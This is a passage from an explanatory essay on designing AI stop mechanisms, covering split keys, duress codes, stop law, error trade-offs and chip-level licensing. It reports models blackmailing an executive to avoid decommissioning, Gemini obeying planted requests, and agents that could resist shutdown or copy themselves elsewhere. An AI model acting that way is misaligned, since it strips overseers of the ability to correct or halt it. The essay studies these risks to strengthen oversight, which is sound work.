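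Cryptographers can split a key in a similar way. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret into shares so that a chosen number of them reveal it and any smaller number reveal nothing. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The designer draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each person one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two of these points determine the line, and so the 7. With only one point, a line could be drawn through any possible secret. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single share gives no hint of the secret.

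Rebuilding the key in one place gives a thief a moment to copy it. The company can avoid this by giving each person their own complete key and programming the receiver to require two valid signatures.

The rule also determines how easily somebody can block a stop. Suppose each key has a 5% chance of theft in a year, each holder has a 10% chance of being out of reach when the agent needs to stop, and all these events are independent:

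| Who must sign | Chance that thieves can force a stop | Chance that too few holders are in reach | People to threaten to force a stop | People to threaten to prevent one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only holder | 5% | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 19% | 2 | 1 |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% | 2 | 2 |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 0.1% | 1 | 3 |

If any k of n holders can stop the agent, a criminal has to threaten k of them to force a stop and n − k + 1 to prevent one. These numbers add up to n + 1, so for a fixed number of holders, requiring one more signature means the criminal must threaten one more person to force a stop and one fewer to prevent it.

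Designers of nuclear launch systems most want to prevent a launch, so they accept that one reluctant officer can block it. If a stop button followed the same rule, one reluctant or frightened person could keep a dangerous agent running. For the research agent, it makes more sense to let any one of three people stop it and require two to restart it. Two people should also have to approve any change to the list of keys, or an insider could remove the other holders.

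### Codes that signal duress

A duress code lets an operator obey a threat while secretly reporting it. She memorises two codes, one for ordinary use and one to enter if somebody is forcing her. The system appears to respond normally to the second code but alerts the guards.

In *Panic Passwords* (2008), Jeremy Clark and Urs Hengartner showed that a scheme with one normal password and one panic password is secure only under narrow assumptions. An attacker who knows how it works can make the victim enter a different valid password each time, until she has used both. He can also demand both passwords and pick one at random, which gives him an even chance of using the one that raises no alarm. In one of their alternatives, the real password is five dictionary words, and any other five dictionary words act as a panic password. The victim can then give up many passwords without revealing the real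 one. A misspelt word still counts as an ordinary error.

The controller would need a rule for responding to a panic code from a coerced operator. It could show "agent stopped" on the screen while the agent kept running, which would protect the work. But the company would then have a system that could fake its own shutdown, and an operator might not know whether to believe the screen later. It would be safer for the controller to stop the agent, alert the guards and block any restart until two other people approved it. The controller doesn't need to tell the agent which code the operator entered.

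Duress codes don't help if the criminal wants the agent to keep running. He can stand beside the operator and tell her not to press the button. She then sends no message in which she could hide a warning, and the wire stays at 0 volts, as it does when nothing is wrong. A hidden alarm under the desk would help if people outside could respond by sending the stop themselves. Giving keys to colleagues in other buildings would also let someone else send it. If the agent instead needed regular signed permission to continue, as Holtman suggested, the criminal would have to force the operator to send something, and she could use the duress code.

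The agent itself might make the threat. Perez describes a 2025 Anthropic study that placed leading models in a simulated company and threatened them with decommissioning. The models blackmailed the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs. Splitting the shutdown key among several people helps against such an agent only if few of them must sign to stop it. If there are two key holders and both must sign, the agent can prevent shutdown by frightening either one. Perez cautions that these tests use stylised dilemmas, that the models often suspect a test, and that nobody knows how common such behaviour is in real use. Even so, the study is a reason to keep the key holders' names and private correspondence from the agent.

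### Who may order a stop in law

Engineers can add a key to the agent's list, but they can't settle who should have one. For older machines, the law often decides. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge order one. Open access leads to misuse, and Perez reports that one British rail company counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018. Railways mostly fine the culprits afterwards, so the driver doesn't need to judge a passenger's motives before taking an alarm seriously.

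The law is much less complete for AI systems. Perez examined forty instruments, including statutes, technical standards and company policies, and found only seven with a binding stop requirement. Three of these, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, target an AI system in operation. The other four target a service, a licence or a flow of information.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine. The company that builds the system must ensure that a human overseer can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The organisation that uses the system assigns the overseer. Perez points out that no public authority may press the button or order the overseer to press it. The Act also doesn't specify what evidence justifies a stop or what happens if the overseer is wrong. National authorities can have a risky system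 withdrawn from the market, but the company may get up to 15 working days to act first.

In Korea, the head of any central government agency may ask a company to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. Vietnam's agencies may require a suspension after a serious incident. In both countries, officials have the authority but the company operates the switch. An agent that obeys a signal would therefore detect only the company's key, as in the 3 a.m. example.

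Authority over a system can also pass to another firm without any change to the keys the system obeys. Under the EU Act, a firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system takes over the legal duties of the original provider, which may still be running the underlying model. If a buyer rebranded the research agent, the agent would keep obeying the seller's stop key, and might not recognise the buyer's, until somebody updated its list of accepted keys.

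Perez also used two language models to code 1,213 recorded incidents in which AI systems caused harm. In about 80%, nobody stopped the system. He judged that a stop had been possible but absent in 632 incidents. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of these, and technology in 126. The technical means were more often missing, however, for physical harms and autonomous systems. These figures depend on judgements about what could have happened, but they suggest that a better stop button would not have been enough in most of the cases.

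The June 2026 directive to Anthropic relied on export controls, which restrict foreign access to technology, because the government had no stopping power designed for AI. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Anthropic restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the method of bypassing its safeguards. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

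### The AI Kill Switch Act

The bill that Lieu and Moran introduced in July would create a stopping power of this kind. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a system that can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). Under Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the outline of the bill is as follows:

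- It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year from offering them to others.
- Companies must report covered incidents to the department within 15 days.
- Companies that break the rules face fines of up to $2 million a day, rising to $20 million if they ignore an emergency order.

Perez explains that under the bill, a company could ask for reconsideration of an order within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The department would have to decide within five days, and the company could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. This is close to the argument for an agent that obeys every valid stop command, because people examine whether the order was justified after the system has halted. But a wrong order would take effect at once, and Perez notes that the bill sets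 no time limit on orders and no conditions for restarting.

The bill might not cover the incident that prompted it, the breach at Hugging Face. It applies only to incidents that happen outside structured testing and to systems that companies offer to others. The breach began inside one of OpenAI's own tests and involved a model the company had not released.

An order also has to reach somebody who can carry it out. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, call the person or firm with technical control of a switch its intervention owner, and warn that this may not be the system's developer. If the research agent runs on rented servers and calls another company's model, one firm can stop the model's answers, a second can shut down the agent's server, and a third can cut the power. An official trying to stop the agent would have to find out which switches to use and who controlled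 them. The Kill Switch Act addresses the company that operates the AI system, and Perez notes that it would give the Secretary no power over the firms that supply the computing.

On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. In the next Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring describes support for mandatory kill switches in both parties, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while Republicans hold the White House.

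## How should false stops be weighed against missed stops?

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. A marked stop button was within reach of anyone nearby. Over the next 22 minutes, more than a dozen people walked past, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026). Two of them briefly tried to help, but nobody pressed the button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later, according to Perez.

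A missed stop usually means that somebody tried to stop a system and failed, but at Davis nobody tried to stop the escalator, and it kept running. Trained people also hold back. Perez cites a 2017 aviation study in which pilots broke off only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules required them to break off every one.

After McCluskey's death, the transit authority stressed that anyone may press the red button, according to The Nightly's *Escalator accident*. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to look for the buttons as they approach an escalator. In July the same escalator caught another rider's clothing. This time the person ahead pressed the button, and the rider escaped with a hand injury, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). The publicity may have helped, but one rescue isn't enough evidence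 to tell.

Stopping an escalator can also hurt people. On 6 May 2026, a crowded escalator at Thiruvananthapuram Central, a railway station in southern India, jerked to a halt and several passengers fell. Hindustan Times' *Escalator halt at Thiruvananthapuram station leaves few passengers injured* reports the railway's preliminary finding that the emergency button triggered the stop. Witnesses in The New Indian Express' *Two injured as escalator malfunctions at Thiruvananthapuram Central Railway Station* instead say the escalator reversed. Fletcher (2026), in *India’s Southern Railway Orders Probe After Sudden Escalator Reversal*, mentions both a stop, perhaps after an accidental press, and a slow backward movement.

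Washington's transit officials once avoided publicising the stop buttons on their escalators because they feared pranksters would press them and cause injuries of this kind. They ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider.

### Why one error rises as the other falls

The operator of the research agent faces a similar choice when she sets a sensor's threshold. Suppose the agent stops when the voltage on the wire exceeds that threshold. The reading averages 1 volt when nobody presses the button and 5 volts when somebody does. Damp, worn contacts and electrical noise scatter the readings around both averages, with a standard deviation of 1 volt.

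| Threshold | Chance that a reading without a press stops the agent | Chance that a press fails to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 volts | 16% | 0.1% |
| 3 volts | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 4 volts | 0.1% | 16% |

Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, while better wiring can reduce both. If new cable halves the standard deviation, the probability of each error with a 3-volt threshold falls to about 0.003%.

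Other filters that block false stops can also block real ones. Engineers can make the system ignore any voltage that lasts less than a second, so that lightning doesn't stop the agent, but it will then also ignore a quick press of the button. A receiver that requires a valid signature rejects forgeries, but also genuine orders with one garbled character. Conversely, a system that stops readily may also obey false orders, as Gemini did with planted requests in the ShutdownMod tests.

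Frequent false signals can also cause missed stops because people learn to ignore them. In 2014 a release of methyl mercaptan, a toxic gas, killed four workers at a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas. Alarms had warned the control room of high pressure, but the staff attributed the pressure to a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes. An operator who has restarted the research agent after ten spurious stops may restart it after the eleventh without investigating, or disconnect the sensor. Designers who lower the threshold as a precaution have to account for this risk.

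### Stopping on a signal or on silence

In the designs discussed so far, the agent runs until a stop signal arrives. With Holtman's signed permissions to continue, it runs only while it has an unexpired permission. If messages are lost, the first rule can cause a missed stop and the second can cause a false stop.

| What happens | Agent stops when a signal arrives | Agent stops when permission expires |
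|---|---|---|
| Somebody jams the network or cuts the cable | Missed stop | False stop |
| The controller that sends the messages crashes | Missed stop | False stop |
| A thief uses the operator's key | False stop | Missed stop, because he keeps renewing the permission |
| The operator falls asleep | The agent keeps running | The agent stops, unless a program renews the permission |
| The agent tries to keep running | It has to block one message | It has to obtain a valid message every time |

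Under the first rule, jamming causes a missed stop only if the operator wants to stop the agent at that time. Under the second rule, jamming itself stops the agent, which is a false stop unless the operator wanted one.

If an agent stops only when it receives an authenticated signal, a saboteur needs the key to cause a false stop but can cause a missed stop by cutting the cable. If it stops whenever its permission expires without being renewed, cutting the cable causes a false stop, and a missed stop requires the key. Expiring permission is the better rule for a system that could be catastrophic if it kept running and does little harm when it stops. It is a poor rule for software that controls a hospital's oxygen supply, where a false stop could kill patients.

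Expiring permission also means that an agent stops by default when its company can't decide whether to stop it. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, says in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build, because a shutdown hurts their operations and competitiveness. But a company would be tempted to write a program that renews the permission every minute, and the agent would then keep running when the company did nothing. At Davis station, such a program would have kept the escalator running, because the program itself would not have failed.

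Railways treated a missing signal as a warning long before computers. In 1898 London's Metropolitan Railway required the guard of a stalled train to walk back along the line and clip small explosive charges, called detonators, to the rail. A driver whose wheels set one off had to stop and then go forward with caution. If he saw no further signal, the rules required him to treat its absence as a danger signal. Process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, commonly apply the same idea by moving to a safe state when a safety sensor loses power or its signal fails. Perez notes that this is the dominant industry practice, though the main standard does not require it.

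A dead-man's switch stops a machine unless a person keeps renewing permission for it to run. A train driver has to hold down a pedal or handle, and the brakes come on when he lets go. In January 2003, a driver lost consciousness near Waterfall, south of Sydney, probably after a heart attack. The pedal responded to weight, and the weight of his legs held it in its running position. The train left the track on a curve, killing him and six passengers.

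A watchdog timer does the same for a program. The program has to reset a counter at regular intervals, and if it hangs, the counter runs out and the computer restarts. In July 1997 a watchdog timer repeatedly restarted the computer on NASA's Mars Pathfinder lander because an unimportant task was sometimes holding up an urgent one. The restarts delayed observations until engineers corrected the fault from Earth. A watchdog detects a frozen program but not one that keeps resetting the counter while doing the wrong thing, so the research agent's permission has to come from outside the agent.

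The designers also have to decide how long a permission lasts. Suppose the controller sends one every minute and the network loses one message in a hundred. If each permission lasts a minute, the agent stops falsely about 14 times a day. If each lasts three minutes, a false stop requires three losses in a row, which happens about once in two years. But the agent can then run for up to three minutes after the operator withdraws permission, which may be long enough to copy itself elsewhere. The false-stop estimates assume that losses are independent. A ten-minute network failure would outlast a three-minute permission and stop the agent falsely.

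### Chips that stop without a licence

Permission to run can also expire in the chip itself. Mark Nitzberg, director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests in Hall's article that each data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop working without it. Vermeer says that existing tools can isolate a system as long as defenders know where it is running. If chips stopped by themselves, defenders would not need to know this, at least for a copy of the research agent that had moved to an unknown machine containing such chips.

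James Petrie's 2024 paper on offline licensing works out a design of this kind in more detail. A chip stays disabled unless it holds an unused licence from a regulator. The chip doesn't have to be online, so jamming its network connection can't stop it. Petrie judged that manufacturers could add a minimal version to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that runs the hardware, provided the chips had certain common security features. Public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, had them. The firmware version was still vulnerable to physical attack by someone with the right equipment, though repeating the attack on thousands of chips could be difficult.

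His *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which Perez cites as an example of hardware enforcement, addresses that weakness. It proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each chip, each of which checks the licence independently. A block first generates a random number that the regulator's signature must cover, so an old licence can't be reused. An attacker who disables one block still has to get past all the others.

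Petrie and several co-authors have also proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, in which a separate processor would sit beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that protects both from tampering. The processor would monitor how the owner uses the chip and enforce rules that the parties could update later. One rule could be that the chip runs only with a current licence. The processor could also check other promises, such as a limit on the size of a training run.

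All three were published as designs, and there is no public record of a large deployment of any of them. In September 2026 Nitzberg still described the message every minute as something that could be built, and called a kill switch for AI "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". In October Perez found no leading AI developer whose safety framework provides for halting a model that is already running. Even if manufacturers began fitting new chips with licences now, an escaped agent could look for older chips without them.

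False stops become more frequent as the number of chips grows. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips that each need a message every minute to keep running, and each message has a one-in-a-million chance of going missing. About one chip in the data centre would then stop every ten minutes, or 144 a day. A large training run divides its work among many chips, so one idle chip can hold up the rest. Licences that last a month would make false stops rare, but a regulator might then have to wait up to a month to stop an agent. If one office issues every licence, a fault or an attack there could eventually stop every chip that depends on it, including those in hospitals and banks.

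### Letting several channels vote

Process plants deal with both errors by installing several sensors and combining their readings by vote. The research agent could have three separate stop channels, such as a wire, a radio link and a telephone line. Suppose each channel has a 0.001 chance of producing a false signal on a given day, and a 0.01 chance of failing to deliver a genuine one.

If the agent stops when any two of the three channels signal, a false stop needs two or three false signals on the same day:

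3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

A missed stop needs two or three channels to fail when the operator presses the button:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The other arrangements follow in the same way:

| The agent stops when | False stop, per day | Missed stop, per genuine order |
|---|---|---|
| Its only channel signals | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Either of two channels signals | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
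| Both of two channels signal | 0.000001 | 0.02 |
| Any two of three channels signal | 0.000003 | 0.0003 |

With two channels, engineers have to choose which error to reduce, and the other roughly doubles. A third channel lets them reduce both, making false stops about 330 times rarer than with a single channel and missed stops about 34 times rarer.

These figures are correct only if the channels fail independently. Suppose a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that affects all three, such as a shared power supply or a bug in software that they all use. The chance that this cause blocks a genuine order is then 0.001, and no voting rule can help, because all three channels are silent. With two-of-three voting, the total chance of a missed stop rises from 0.0003 to about 0.0012. The chance of a false stop rises from 0.000003 to about 0.0001, which is more than thirty times as high.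 Adding a fourth identical channel would hardly change either figure. Making the channels different, with separate power, separate routes and software from separate teams, would reduce both figures more.

The device that counts the votes is another shared cause of failure. If all three channels end at one receiver that fails to act on one order in a hundred, the chance of a missed stop is back to about 0.01, however good the channels are. The calculation does not apply to an agent that resists shutdown, because its attacks are not random. If it found a way to block one channel, it would try the others.

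To choose between arrangements, the operator also has to compare how bad the two kinds of error are. Suppose she has to stop the agent once a year. Two-of-three voting then produces about 0.001 false stops and 0.0003 missed stops a year, while stopping on either of two channels produces about 0.73 false stops and 0.0001 missed stops. The second arrangement produces roughly 0.73 more false stops a year and 0.0002 fewer missed ones, so it is better only if a missed stop is more than about 3,700 times as bad as a false one.

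Letting any one of three channels stop the agent, the arrangement that suited the key holders, is better than two-of-three voting when the ratio of harm from a missed stop to harm from a false stop is above the same threshold. If a false stop loses a day of experiments, a missed stop that lets an agent escape might well be harmful enough to exceed that threshold. If a false stop shuts down a city's water treatment, the ratio is much smaller.

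Designers can decide separately whether a signal should stop everything. Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to look for the least disruptive intervention that will end an incident, since broader ones cause more collateral damage. The controller could pause new work when one channel signals a stop, and cut the power only when two agree. With the same figures, a false pause would happen about once a year and a false power cut about once in 900 years. A genuine order would fail to cause even a pause only if all three channels failed at once, which would happen about one time in a million if the channels were independent.

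### When stopping does the damage

For ordinary halts, Washington's escalators used a "glide stop", which brought the steps gently to rest within 60 inches. An emergency stop takes effect at once, and Technical Safety BC's *Ask a Safety Officer Escalator Safety* advises people on a runaway escalator to hold the handrail and brace themselves, because the braking can be sudden. International machinery standards also distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing a machine to a controlled stop before cutting it. A gentler stop lowers the harm of each false alarm, so designers can use a more sensitive trigger.

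In some systems an immediate stop is the dangerous option. In a chemical plant, for instance, the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. On current British trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes automatically if the train is at a platform. Between stations, the driver decides whether to stop immediately or continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely.

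If a stop is delayed, the person who sent the signal may think it has failed. In 2013 an electrical fault filled a London Underground carriage with smoke at Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm but saw no response and couldn't open the doors. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out of the ends of the carriages onto the track. Similarly, an operator who presses the button and sees the research agent still working may start pulling out cables, which could do more harm than the agent would. The controller should immediately confirm that it has received the order and report how long the shutdown will take.

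Suppose the agent is heating a furnace and moving a large set of results to a new disk when the stop signal comes. A sudden power cut could crack the sample in the furnace. It could also destroy results if the agent deletes each old file before it finishes writing the new copy. Engineers can prevent this loss by requiring the agent to write and check the whole copy before it deletes anything. An interruption then leaves two copies of some files, which is harmless. The furnace needs a separate program that lowers the temperature slowly after the agent has stopped.

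It would be safer for the controller to block the agent's commands at once and run a short, fixed list of cleanup steps itself. It shouldn't simply give the agent ten minutes to clean up, because a misbehaving agent can do a lot in that time. Perez points out that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent. The list therefore has to include cancelling them, and the controller needs its own record of them because it can no longer ask the agent.

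A system that stops when its permission expires needs more preparation than one that stops when an operator presses a button. The operator can first check that a furnace is empty, for example, but a permission can run out at any moment. The controller must therefore be able to bring the equipment safely to rest from every state the agent can reach.

Stopping a system can also make it dangerous. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, above the town of Lac-Mégantic. He set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. The locomotive later caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and, as railway instructions directed, switched off its electrical breakers. With the locomotive off, the air pressure leaked away,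 and just before one in the morning the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

The firefighters had correctly stopped a burning engine, but that engine was holding the train in place. Canada's regulator responded with rules on securing stopped trains, including a ban on leaving locomotives unattended on main track when coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods. Engineers can similarly find out what depends on the research agent's running program, such as a cooling pump or a locked valve, and give each of these a mechanism that works when the program is off and the power is out. They can test this before the agent starts work by cutting the power while the furnace is cold and checking that nothing moves.
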